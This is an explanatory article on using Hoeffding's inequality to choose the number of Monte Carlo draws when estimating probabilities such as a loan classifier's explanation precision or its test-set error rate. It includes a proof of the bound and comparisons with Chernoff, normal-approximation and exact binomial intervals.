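# Hoeffding bounds for choosing the number of Monte Carlo draws

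## Estimating a probability by counting random draws

Monte Carlo estimation approximates an average or a probability that nobody can compute exactly in reasonable time. *Monte Carlo, and Other Kinds of Stochastic Simulation* (2003) describes the method as drawing independent samples from the distribution of interest and averaging them. With enough samples, the average comes close to the true value. For probabilities, a simple formula gives a number of samples that is enough. The formula follows from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, and it holds whatever the true probability is.

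Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a program that reads a loan application and outputs "accept" or "reject". Each application consists of 53 yes/no features, such as whether the person owns a car or has ever missed a payment. The classifier rejects one applicant, who asks why, and the bank points to three of the 53 answers. Those three answers explain the decision well only if they nearly always lead to rejection. So the applicant wants to know how often the classifier would reject people who share these three features. (This is the precision of the explanation, which *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) defines as the probability that the classifier's output stays the same on inputs that fit the explanation.)

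The direct method is to list every possible applicant with those three features, run the classifier on each and count the rejections. Fixing three features leaves 50 free, so the list has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) entries. At a million applications a second, the count takes almost 36 years, and each further feature doubles the time. Some classifiers allow shortcuts, but others probably don't, even some that look simple. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) discusses linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. Computing the probability exactly for these models is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and computer scientists do not expect a fast method for that.

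### Draws and the sample average

Sampling replaces the list with a small random selection from it. We keep the applicant's three features, set each of the other 50 by flipping a fair coin, and run the classifier on the result. We record 1 if it rejects and 0 if it accepts. Each random case scored this way is a *draw*, and its score is an *indicator variable*, a random quantity that equals 1 when the event of interest happens and 0 when it does not. The chance that a draw scores 1 is the *true probability*, p, which here equals the fraction that the 36-year count would give. After n draws, we estimate p by the *sample average*, the number of ones divided by n. If 600 of 738 draws end in rejection, the estimate is 0.813.

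The true probability p depends on the distribution from which the draws are taken. Coin flips make all 2⁵⁰ combinations equally likely, but real applicants' features are related. For example, people with a mortgage usually own a home. Drawing from the bank's files would therefore give a different p, possibly a very different one, and taking more draws from the wrong distribution would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Subercaseaux and colleagues illustrate their method with a rejected loan customer, for whom a 95% explanation means that 95% of applicants with the same profile would also be rejected. However, their formal definition fills in the missing features uniformly at random, as the coin flips do.

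The draws must also be *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the others. Suppose p is 0.8 and a faulty program generates one random applicant and copies it 738 times. The sample average is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it always misses p by at least 0.2, however many copies the program makes. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, stresses that Hoeffding's proof fails without independence and that the average of dependent variables may never converge to the expected value.

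### How many draws are enough

Two numbers state how good the estimate has to be. The *additive error*, ε, is the largest distance allowed between the sample average and p, in absolute terms. With ε = 0.05, an estimate of 0.81 is good enough if p lies anywhere between 0.76 and 0.86. No finite number of draws makes that certain, because a freak run of draws is always possible. So the second number, δ, is the allowed chance of a miss, and 1 − δ is the *confidence level*: the least probability that the estimate lands within ε of p. Hoeffding's inequality, whose proof comes in the next section, guarantees both if the number of independent draws satisfies

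n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rounding up to whole draws gives, for example:

| Additive error ε | Chance of a miss δ | Confidence level | Draws n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 95% | 185 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 99% | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 95% | 18,445 |

Improving accuracy takes many more draws than improving confidence. The required number of draws is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the draws, from 185 to 738, and cutting it to a tenth multiplies them by a hundred. Confidence has a smaller effect because δ is inside a logarithm. At ε = 0.05, going from one miss in 20 to one in 100 takes 322 more draws, an increase of 44%. Going to one miss in a million takes 2,902 draws in total, a little less than four times 738. The bank could therefore make a miss 50,000 times less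 likely with about the same increase in draws as halving the error.

Seldin points out that any two of n, ε and δ determine the third, so the formula can also be solved for ε or δ. A bank that can run only 1,000 draws gets an error of about 0.043 at 95% confidence. If it requires an error of 0.02 from the same 1,000 draws, the bound on the chance of a larger error rises to 90%, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

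The number of features does not appear in the formula at all. For a given ε and δ, a classifier with 5,000 free features needs exactly as many draws as one with 50. A draw enters the calculation only as a 0 or a 1, and independent zeros and ones with the same p behave alike whether they come from an enormous classifier or a bent coin. More features make each draw slower to produce, and that is the whole of their effect. People who meet this for the first time often refuse to believe it, especially about opinion polls. A course text, MIT OpenCourseWare's *19.4 Estimation by Random Sampling* (2015), works out that 3,125 randomly chosen voters are enough to estimate a candidate's support to within 0.04 at 95% confidence, whether the electorate is ten thousand people or a billion. (The 3,125 comes from a cruder inequality, Chebyshev's. Hoeffding's formula gives 1,153.)

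The counting problem is still hard. Sampling is fast because it gives only an approximate answer, and Subercaseaux and colleagues attribute the hardness to the demand for extreme precision. If ε is 2⁻⁵⁰, the share of a single applicant in the list, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁰ draws, far more than the list has entries. But hardly anyone needs that precision. Subercaseaux and colleagues remark that a customer offered a 95% explanation would not much mind if the real figure were 94.9997%.

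There is a practical catch when the three features cannot simply be set by hand. A bank that draws whole applications from its files has to throw away everyone who does not match, and n counts only the ones that remain. The section *9.7 Stochastic Simulation* of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence has an example in which the condition holds with probability 0.0128, so that of 1,000 simulated cases only about 13 survive. With n = 13, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.25 with a confidence of just 61%. (The book prints 86%, which does not follow from its own formula.)

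### What the confidence refers to

In the earlier example of 738 draws with 600 rejections, the estimate is 0.813, and with ε = 0.05 the interval around it runs from 0.763 to 0.863. The 95% in the guarantee is a probability over the random draws. It is not the probability that p lies in this particular interval, because p is a fixed, unknown number that is either between 0.763 and 0.863 or not.

The 95% describes what happens over repeated sampling. If a thousand auditors each made their own 738 draws, their intervals would vary, and on average at least 950 of them would contain p. An auditor cannot tell from a single interval whether it contains p. Koller and Friedman, whose textbook is quoted on the page *Hoeffding Bound*, explain this in terms of data sets. They write that most possible data sets give a good estimate, and that the fraction of bad ones shrinks exponentially as n grows.

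The MIT text gives an example of the wrong reading. A pollster finds that 1,250 of 3,125 voters (40%) favor a candidate, and announces a 95% chance that more than a third of the electorate does. If the true share is 30%, the chance that it exceeds a third is zero, because 30% is less than a third. Meyer (2013), in *Sampling & Confidence*, makes the same point about bacteria in a river, where the true average is "unknown, but not a random variable", and advises anyone who hears a claim at a high confidence level to ask what random experiment lies behind it.

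If an engineer can prove from the classifier's code that p is at least 0.9, then the interval from 0.763 to 0.863 is certainly one of the misses, even though the bank did everything right. Getting a probability for p itself requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior distribution, an assumption about how plausible each value of p was before any draws. Hoeffding's formula uses no such assumption, so it is easy to apply but can't give a probability for p.

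Trained people get this wrong all the time. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, among them researchers, clinicians and statisticians. In one of these studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval, one of them being that the true mean lies inside it with 95% probability. Only about 2% recognized all six as false, and experience made no real difference. I would not lean on the 2%, since

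 one of the six statements was that "we can be 95% confident" that the mean lies in the interval, a phrase that many careful people would let pass, and other researchers have criticized the questionnaire. Still, when a Spanish team repeated the test, between 50% and 80% of first-year students accepted each of the false statements.

### Additive and relative error

An additive error of 0.01 is one percentage point, whatever p is. If p = 0.5, it allows estimates from 0.49 to 0.51, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If p = 0.001, it allows estimates from 0 to 0.011, so the estimate may be zero or eleven times p. *Relative error* measures the distance as a fraction of p. A relative error of 10% is ±0.05 when p = 0.5 and ±0.0001 when p = 0.001. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) notes that when the quantity is small, a good estimate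 in the additive sense is typically a poor one in the relative sense.

Suppose an event has probability p = 0.001 and we estimate it from 185 draws. About 83% of the time, every draw scores 0, so the estimate is 0. That is well within the guaranteed ±0.1, but it doesn't distinguish an event that happens once in a thousand cases from one that never happens.

Good relative accuracy for rare events takes many draws. According to *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (2022), reducing the standard deviation of the estimate (roughly, its typical error) to a fraction r of p takes (1 − p)/(r²p) draws. For r = 0.1, that is 100 draws when p = 0.5 and 99,900 when p = 0.001. *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables* (2014) describes the number of draws needed for small p as "extravagant". The number is also hard to choose in advance because it depends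 on p, which the draws are meant to estimate.

Hoeffding's formula avoids that problem only by fixing the error in absolute terms. Someone who already suspects that p is near 0.001 can set ε = 0.0001, and the formula then gives about 184 million draws at 95% confidence. A normal approximation in the 2022 paper gives around 737,000, some 250 times fewer. Hoeffding's formula gives a larger number because it must hold for every possible p, including values near 0.5, where the scores vary most.

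### Several estimates at once

Meyer also suggests that anyone who hears a confident claim ask how many other experiments people tried and did not report. The *union bound* gives a simple way to account for them. The chance that at least one of several estimates misses is at most the sum of their separate chances of missing. If the bank estimates the rejection rate for two different sets of three features, each with δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most 0.10, even if the estimates depend on each other. To keep the joint chance at 0.05, the bank can allow each estimate 0.025, which at ε = 0.05 raises the draws for each from 738 to 877. Seldin explains that the 2 in ln(2/δ) also comes from the union bound, because an estimate can miss by being too high or too low and the formula adds the two chances.

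## Hoeffding's inequality and the sample size it gives

The sample average of n independent draws, written p̂, can miss p by being too high or too low. Hoeffding's inequality puts the same limit on both chances:

P(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²) and P(p̂ ≤ p − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

With the bank's 738 draws and ε = 0.05, exp(−2nε²) is 0.025, so the chance that the estimate misses p by ε or more in either direction is at most 0.05. The bank can use these bounds without knowing p because their right-hand sides do not contain it. The proof is short and also shows why the formula often gives many more draws than are needed.

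### The proof

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, as do most results of this kind, according to Bloch's *Probably Approximately Correct Learnability* (2020). If a random quantity Y is never negative, then P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y]/t for every t > 0, where E[Y] is the average value of Y. For example, if the average income in a town is $40,000 and nobody's income is negative, at most a tenth of the residents can earn $400,000 or more, because a larger group would push the average above $40,000 even if everyone else earned nothing.

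Markov's inequality is nearly useless when applied directly to the sample average. With p = 0.8, it bounds the chance that p̂ reaches 0.85 by 0.8/0.85, or 94%, and more draws don't improve the figure. Bloch gets a tighter bound by applying the inequality to an increasing function of the miss. Squaring the miss gives Chebyshev's inequality. Since the variance of a 0-1 score is at most 1/4, the chance of a miss is then at most 1/(4nε²), which is 13.6% for 738 draws. Using an exponential function instead leads to Hoeffding's inequality, which lowers the bound to 5%. Doubling the draws halves Chebyshev's bound to 6.8% but reduces Hoeffding's to about 0.12%.

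Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the scores and let s be any positive number. The average p̂ is at least p + ε exactly when the sum of the differences Xᵢ − p is at least nε. Multiplying by s and exponentiating both sides doesn't change when this happens, and it makes the left side positive, so Markov's inequality applies:

P(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[exp(s(X₁ − p) + … + s(Xₙ − p))].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For independent variables, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. All n factors are the same here, so

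P(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · (E[e^(s(X − p))])ⁿ.

Only this step uses independence, and it fails for the faulty program that copies one applicant 738 times. That program's scores are all equal, so the average of the product is E[e^(738s(X − p))], which is far larger than the product of the 738 separate averages.

One factor is left to bound. Since X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise,

E[e^(s(X − p))] = (1 − p)e^(−sp) + pe^(s(1 − p)).

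*Hoeffding's lemma* states that this is at most e^(s²/8), whatever p is. To prove it, take the logarithm and call it L:

L(s) = −sp + ln(1 − p + pe^s).

We have L(0) = 0, and the derivative is L′(s) = q − p, where q = pe^s/(1 − p + pe^s). Since q = p when s = 0, L′(0) = 0. The second derivative is L″(s) = q(1 − q) = 1/4 − (q − 1/2)², which is never more than 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, L(s) ≤ s²/8, which proves the lemma.

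Putting the lemma into the bound gives

P(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ exp(−snε + ns²/8).

This holds for every positive s, so we may pick the s that makes the right side smallest. The exponent is a parabola in s with its lowest point at s = 4ε, where it equals −4nε² + 2nε² = −2nε². For misses on the low side, the same argument works with 1 − X in place of X. Adding the two chances gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²).

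Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, takes the same route for 0-1 variables. (Readers who check the algebra there will find a missing factor n in the derivative of the exponent and a missing square in the last line of the lemma's proof. Neither slip affects the results.)

### Solving for n, and for ε

The chance of a miss is at most δ if 2exp(−2nε²) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the formula for n that the bank used, and solving the same expression for ε gives the guaranteed error:

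n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) and ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

*MCPA* (2019), a paper on estimating how often a property holds when a program runs, gives both the two-sided and one-sided forms. If only one direction of error matters, such as when the applicant worries only that the bank overstates the rejection rate, the 2 inside the logarithm becomes 1. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this lowers the required number of draws from 738 to 600.

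Ngo (2026) applies the formula for ε to computer security in the thesis *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in a company network. Ngo models such a network as a graph whose edges are the steps an attacker could take from an ordinary account toward an administrator's. Some edges exist only while a particular user is logged in to a particular computer, so the graph keeps changing. The defender places a limited number of decoy machines and wants to know how often an attacker would still get through. Ngo estimates this by averaging the attacker's success over 100,000 random graphs. With δ = 0.01, ε is √(ln 200/200,000), or 0.00515, so the average is within about half a percentage point of the true value at 99% confidence. The same calculation appears in an earlier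 paper on which that part of the thesis is based, *Catch Me if You Can* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen, 2023).

Some of the comparisons in the thesis are finer than the guaranteed error of about half a percentage point. Against an attacker who can't recognize decoys, two of the placement methods result in attacker success rates of 0.7293 and 0.7325. Hoeffding's bound on a single evaluation can't rank methods that differ by only 0.0032, although the thesis runs ten trials of each experiment, which should help. The ±0.00515 also doesn't cover the difference between the synthetic and real log-in patterns described in the thesis. In the synthetic networks, each log-in edge is present with probability one half, whereas log-in records from a real organization showed sessions that bunch in working hours and often come and go together.

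### Why the bound is loose

The formula gives at least 95% confidence with 738 draws at ε = 0.05, but the actual confidence is higher. Under the binomial distribution, which is the exact distribution of the number of ones, the chance of a miss is about 0.7% when p = 0.5 and about 0.07% when p = 0.8, so the bank would have more than 99% confidence while claiming 95%.

Much of the slack arises because the lemma replaces L″(s) with 1/4, the largest variance that a 0-1 variable can have. When s is small, q is close to p, so L″(s) is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single draw. At p = 0.5 this variance is 1/4, so the replacement adds no slack. At p = 0.05 it is 0.0475, and the lemma overstates it more than five times. Bloch gives a second proof of the lemma that makes the replacement explicit. It shows that the second derivative is the variance of a reweighted version of X, then replaces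 that variance with its maximum.

Leaving out the lemma avoids that loss. We keep the exact factor, write r = p + ε, and look for the s that minimizes e^(−sr)(1 − p + pe^s). The best choice is the s at which q equals r, and the result is the *Chernoff bound* in its sharper form:

P(p̂ ≥ p + ε) ≤ exp(−n·KL(p + ε‖p)).

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a coin with probability r and a coin with probability p, it is

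KL(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

KL(r‖p) is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Over a long series of tosses of a coin with heads probability r, it is the average evidence per toss in favor of r over p, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under r and p. A coin with heads probability p is unlikely to give a sample average of p + ε because the tosses would look as if they came from a coin with heads probability p + ε, and KL(p + ε‖p) measures how strongly each toss, on average, favors that other coin.

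Hoeffding's form follows from the KL bound by *Pinsker's inequality*, which for two coins reads KL(r‖p) ≥ 2(r − p)². For fixed p, both sides are zero and have zero slope at r = p. The second derivative in r is 1/(r(1 − r)) on the left and 4 on the right. The left one is at least 4, again because r(1 − r) can't exceed 1/4, so the left side of the inequality is never smaller than the right. When r − p = ε, exp(−n·KL) is therefore at most exp(−2nε²).

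Now suppose that the bank asks for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 and already knows that p is at most 0.05. The worst case in that range is p = 0.05, where KL(0.06‖0.05) is 0.000992. Hoeffding's exponent, 2ε², is only 0.0002. Allowing 0.025 for each direction, the number of draws is ln(40)/0.000992, or 3,719. (Misses on the low side are less likely here, so a bank that split the 0.05 unevenly could manage with about 3,510.) Other methods give quite different numbers for the same task:

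| Method | What it uses about p | Draws n | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | nothing | 18,445 | yes |
| Hoeffding's intermediate bound | p ≤ 0.05 | 11,276 | yes |
| Chebyshev | p ≤ 0.05 | 9,500 | yes |
| Chernoff's KL form | p ≤ 0.05 | 3,719 | yes |
| Normal approximation | p ≤ 0.05 | 1,825 | no |

Although Chebyshev's inequality is cruder than Hoeffding's, it gives a sample size almost 50% smaller here because it can use the small variance. This advantage disappears at stricter confidence levels. For δ = 0.001, Chebyshev's inequality requires 475,000 draws, compared with 38,005 for Hoeffding's.

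The intermediate bound comes from Hoeffding's paper, and Gerbessiotis restates it. For p below 1/2 it has the form exp(−nε²k), with k = ln((1 − p)/p)/(1 − 2p). At p = 0.05, k is 3.27, compared with the 2 in Hoeffding's inequality. The gain is modest because the bound has to hold for every error size ε with the same k. The hardest size is ε = 1 − 2p, which is 0.9 here and irrelevant when estimating p to within 0.01.

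The normal approximation treats p̂ as following a bell curve with variance p(1 − p)/n, which gives 1.96² × 0.0475/0.0001 ≈ 1,825 draws. It is usually close, but Slud (1977) proved in *Distribution Inequalities for the Binomial Law* that, for p up to 1/4 and every k at or above the expected number of ones, the chance of k or more ones is larger than the bell curve indicates. The approximation therefore understates the chance that p̂ overshoots p, so 1,825 is a good estimate of the number of draws needed but not a guarantee.

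Hoeffding's number is about ten times the normal one, and this ratio is the product of two factors. Replacing the variance 0.0475 with 1/4 gives a factor of 5.3. The other factor, 1.9, remains even at p = 0.5, where the normal approximation gives 9,604 draws. It comes mostly from Markov's inequality, which is never exact for a bell-shaped quantity. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, writes that the 1963 inequalities stood unimproved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand began to reduce this second factor by inserting missing factors in two of them. The second factor also shrinks as the confidence level rises. For a miss probability of one in a million, Hoeffding's number at p = 0.5 is only about 1.2 times the normal one.

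The KL form saves draws only if something is known about p beforehand. If p could be anything, the worst case is close to 1/2, and the form gives 18,444 draws, one fewer than Hoeffding's. The bank also can't see a p̂ of 0.03 and then put p ≤ 0.05 into the formula as if it had known that beforehand. Exact binomial intervals and bounds that use the observed variance are valid ways to use information from the draws. Hoeffding's formula is at its worst for rare events, because the possible saving grows as p gets smaller.

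### Why 1/ε² and ln(1/δ) are unavoidable

A better formula can remove constant factors, but when p may be near 1/2, no method can avoid the 1/ε² or the logarithm of 1/δ. Suppose one coin lands heads slightly more than 51% of the time and another slightly less than 49%, and we are given one of them without being told which. We could identify it using any method that estimates p to within 0.01, since the estimate would be above 1/2 for the first coin and below 1/2 for the second. So estimating p is at least as hard as telling these two coins apart.

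Telling the two coins apart takes many tosses. In 100 tosses, the first coin produces on average two more heads than the second, but either count typically varies by about five by chance. In 10,000 tosses, the average gap is 200 heads and the typical variation is 50, so a majority vote nearly always picks the right coin. The gap grows in proportion to the number of tosses n, while the variation grows only in proportion to √n. Halving the difference between the coins' probabilities of heads therefore means it takes four times as many tosses to tell them apart equally well, which is where the 1/ε² in the sample size comes from.

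The logarithm comes from bad luck. However long we toss, the first coin can still show more tails than heads, and then the majority vote picks the wrong coin. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, proved that this chance is more than exp(−4nε²)/38.5. It shrinks exponentially, but no faster than that. For it to be at most δ, the number of draws must satisfy

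n ≥ ln(1/(38.5δ))/(4ε²),

where 38.5 stands for 8e√π and the result covers ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/6. With ε = 0.01 and one miss in a million, every method needs at least 25,400 draws, and Hoeffding's formula gives 72,544. The two expressions have the same shape and differ by a factor of less than three.

At the common choice of δ = 0.05, the general theorem gives no useful lower bound, because 38.5 × 0.05 is more than 1 and the logarithm in its formula is negative. We can still get a bound from the two coins. Majority vote is the best possible test between them for a fixed number of tosses, and by the normal approximation it needs about 6,760 tosses to be wrong at most 5% of the time. So any fixed-size method that works for every p needs at least about 6,760 draws at ε = 0.01, compared with Hoeffding's 18,445. I find this bound more useful than the theorem because it shows that a better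 formula could reduce Hoeffding's sample size by at most a factor of about 2.7.

The theorem also applies to methods that do more than average their results, including those that choose each input after seeing the earlier results, provided that the full list of inputs is much longer than the sample. Canetti and colleagues extend it to methods that decide as they go when to stop. Any such method still needs an expected number of draws of order ln(1/δ)/ε² on some function. Stopping early can therefore save many draws in easy cases, but not in every case. A bank that knows p ≤ 0.05 has an easy case because this bound rules out both coins, which is why 3,719 draws can be enough.

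The amount of randomness can be reduced dramatically. Flipping a coin for each of the applicant's 50 free features takes 36,900 flips for 738 draws. Canetti and colleagues show that for a yes/no function of 50 bits there is a scheme with the same ε and δ that needs only about 61 flips in all, though it uses 877 draws. These draws are far from independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them directly, but the proof uses it to show that a suitable scheme exists. The proof doesn't produce the scheme, but Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* presents an explicit algorithm with both counts close to their lower bounds. For most people who run simulations, random numbers take little computation to generate, and independent draws are much easier to program and check.

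### From Chernoff to Hoeffding

The exponential argument behind Hoeffding's inequality is older than the inequality. Its general form is the first theorem of Herman Chernoff's 1952 paper on comparing the efficiency of statistical tests. As Gerbessiotis restates it, for n independent copies of a variable X and any r above its mean, the chance that the average reaches r is at most m(r)ⁿ, where m(r) is the smallest value of E[e^(t(X − r))] over all t. For 0-1 variables, m(r) is exp(−KL(r‖p)). Chernoff also proved that no smaller number can replace m(r), because any smaller number raised to the power n eventually falls below the true probability. The KL form therefore has exactly the right exponent for every p, and its remaining looseness is in factors that change more slowly with n.

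Chernoff later credited the argument to Herman Rubin, and Harald Cramér had published something nearly identical in 1938. *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994), an encyclopedia entry reprinted in the collected works, cites work by Sergei Bernstein from 1924.

In 1958 Okamoto, in *Some inequalities relating to the partial sum of binomial probabilities*, built on Chernoff's paper to derive a bound with a simple exponent, exp(−2nε²), for counts of independent 0-1 trials. The formula for the bank's problem was therefore complete five years before Hoeffding's paper, and some writers name it after Okamoto. Gerbessiotis notes that "Chernoff" and "Hoeffding" often refer to the same bound as well. The exponent in a "Chernoff bound" may be 2ε², a KL divergence or an expression in relative error, and these give very different sample sizes, so a reader should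 check which one a paper uses.

The first theorem in Hoeffding's 1963 paper extends the argument from 0-1 variables to independent variables that take any values between 0 and 1. The variables need not have the same distribution; if they don't, p is the average of their means. The proof uses the fact that the curve e^(sx) bends upward, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Replacing the curve with the line can only increase the average, and the average of the line depends only on the mean of X. The average of e^(sX) for a variable with mean p is therefore no larger than for a coin with probability p. This makes the 0-1 score the worst case among scores between 0 and 1 with a given mean, so any bound proved this way for coins holds for the rest.

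Ngo's simulation depends on this extension because it scores each random graph with a fraction, such as the share of starting points from which an attacker can still reach the administrator's account. The formula for ε applies to these scores unchanged.

The second theorem allows other ranges. If each variable lies between a and b, the bound on each side becomes exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²), and the number of draws becomes

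n ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

At a given confidence level, the number of draws depends only on the ratio of the error to the width of the range. Estimating an average loss between $0 and $100 to within $5 takes 738 draws at 95% confidence, the same as estimating a probability to within 0.05. For a score that runs from −1 to 1, an error of 0.05 takes 2,952 draws because the range is twice as wide as for a probability. The range has to cover every possible value, not just the values seen so far. If a loss is usually below $100 but could reach a million dollars, the width is a million dollars. If a quantity has no upper limit, the formula doesn't give a sample size.

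Hoeffding also dealt with a kind of dependence that is common in practice. Suppose the bank's files contain 1,000 past applicants who share the three features, and an auditor picks some of them at random without picking anyone twice. Each rejection found leaves fewer among the remaining files, so the draws are not independent, but this dependence helps because a run of rejections makes the next one less likely. Greene and Wellner (2017) point to the fourth theorem in Hoeffding's paper, which shows that exponential bounds proved for sampling with replacement also hold for sampling without replacement, so the auditor can still use 738 draws.

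That number does not account for how much of the file the auditor has already read. Reading all 1,000 applications would reduce the error to zero, and 738 is almost three-quarters of them. Serfling (1974) tightened the bound by using n/N, the fraction of the population in the sample. In its usual form, the improved inequality divides Hoeffding's exponent by 1 − (n − 1)/N. This reduces the required number of draws from 738 to 425 when N = 1,000, but the number is still 738 when N is a million.

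## Measuring a classifier's accuracy on a test set

Random inputs are enough to show what a classifier does, but not how often it is wrong. An error is a disagreement with what actually happened, so each draw has to be a past loan whose outcome the bank knows. The bank keeps some of these loans out of the training data, runs the finished classifier on them, and scores each one 1 if the classifier errs and 0 if it is right. Such a collection is a *test set*. The true probability p is now the error rate, the chance that the classifier errs on a new case from the same source. (Accuracy is 1 − p, so an interval for one gives an interval for the other.)

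Labeled test examples can be expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a data set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labeled at an estimated cost of $2 million, or almost $4,000 per contract. Doubling that data set would have cost another $2 million, whereas doubling the number of draws in a simulation takes only a few more seconds.

### Estimating the error rate to within 0.01

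*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates how many test examples are needed to estimate an error rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. It first uses the normal approximation. A 0-1 score has a variance of at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of the average is at most 0.5/√n. At this upper limit, one standard deviation equals 0.01 when n = 2,500, and two standard deviations equal 0.01 when n = 10,000. Using the more exact multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2 gives n = 9,604.

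The chapter then uses the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality to get a guarantee, for which n is ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²), or 14,979, which it gives as roughly 15,000 examples. But its question is about the distance between the estimate and p in either direction, and for that 14,979 examples guarantee only 90% confidence. The two-sided formula gives 18,445. The inequality as printed limits the chance that the classifier looks worse on the test set than it really is. By symmetry, the same number of examples gives the same guarantee against the classifier looking better than it is, which matters more to a bank that is about to rely on it.

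The mistake does little harm in practice, because with 14,979 examples the estimate is within 0.01 of p about 98.6% of the time, even at p = 0.5.

The chapter notes that many popular benchmarks have about 10,000 test examples, and that thousands of papers a year emphasize improvements of 0.01 or less. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of 0.0136, so by that measure an improvement that small could be due to chance. But when two classifiers run on the same examples, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each example, which gives a more precise comparison.

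Suppose a new classifier corrects 200 of the old one's errors on a test set of 10,000 examples and makes 100 new ones. The improvement is 0.01, and because the difference in score is zero on the other 9,700 examples, its standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the average) is only 0.0017. The normal 95% interval runs from 0.0066 to 0.0134, so the improvement is probably real. Hoeffding's inequality can't show this because each difference lies between −1 and 1, which doubles the guaranteed error to 0.027, however rarely the two classifiers disagree.

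### The exact binomial interval

Hoeffding's formula ignores the number of errors when it sets the width of the interval, even though that number is known after the test. If the classifier errs on 50 of 1,000 test examples, the interval at 95% confidence is 5% ± 4.29 points, and the margin would be the same for 500 errors. The *exact binomial* interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, has a width that depends on the number of errors.

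To build the interval, we check whether each candidate value of p could plausibly have produced 50 errors. If p were 7%, we would expect 70 errors, and the chance of seeing 50 or fewer would be about 0.6%. That is too small, so we rule out 7%. If p were 6%, the chance would be about 10%, so we keep 6%. The upper limit is 6.54%, the value of p at which the chance of 50 or fewer errors is 2.5%. The lower limit is 3.73%, the value at which the chance of 50 or more errors is 2.5%.

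The interval has at least 95% confidence for every p. It misses p only if the number of errors falls in one of the two tails of the binomial distribution for that p. Each tail has a probability of at most 2.5%, so by the union bound the probability of a miss is at most 5%.

A computer can find the two limits by trial and error, but there is a shortcut. Take n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The kth smallest is below p exactly when at least k of them are below p, and the chance of that is a binomial tail. The kth smallest number follows a known distribution, the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. So the limits are quantiles of beta distributions, as Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, sets out. For k errors in n examples:

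lower limit = the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

Here these are Beta(50, 951) and Beta(51, 950), and most statistical software has the calculation built in. The table compares the result with three other 95% intervals for the same 50 errors. (The Wilson interval is a refined normal approximation, explained below.)

| Method | Interval for p | Width in points | Guaranteed |
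|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.71% to 9.29% | 8.59 | yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.73% to 6.54% | 2.81 | yes |
| Wilson | 3.81% to 6.53% | 2.72 | no |
| Normal approximation | 3.65% to 6.35% | 2.70 | no |

Hoeffding's interval is three times as wide as the exact one, although both have the same guarantee. The bank would need about 9,400 examples for Hoeffding's interval to be as narrow as the exact one is with 1,000.

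The gap between Hoeffding's interval and the exact one is smaller when errors are common. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) gives the example of a weather forecaster who always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0.26 to 0.50 and the exact one from 0.30 to 0.47. Only the exact interval rules out an error rate of one half, so the choice of interval can still change the conclusion. Langford obtains Hoeffding's interval by loosening the exact one twice, first with the KL form of the bound and then with its quadratic approximation. He recommends the exact calculation now that computers can do it quickly.

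The exact interval also tends to be too wide, because the number of errors is a whole number and the tails can rarely be exactly 2.5%. They are usually smaller, so the interval contains p more than 95% of the time. Thulin shows that it is wider than Wilson's by about 1/n on average, whatever p and the confidence level are, which is a tenth of a percentage point for 1,000 examples. Other exact intervals are shorter but have odd properties. With the shortest, the 90% interval sometimes extends outside the 95% interval for the same data.

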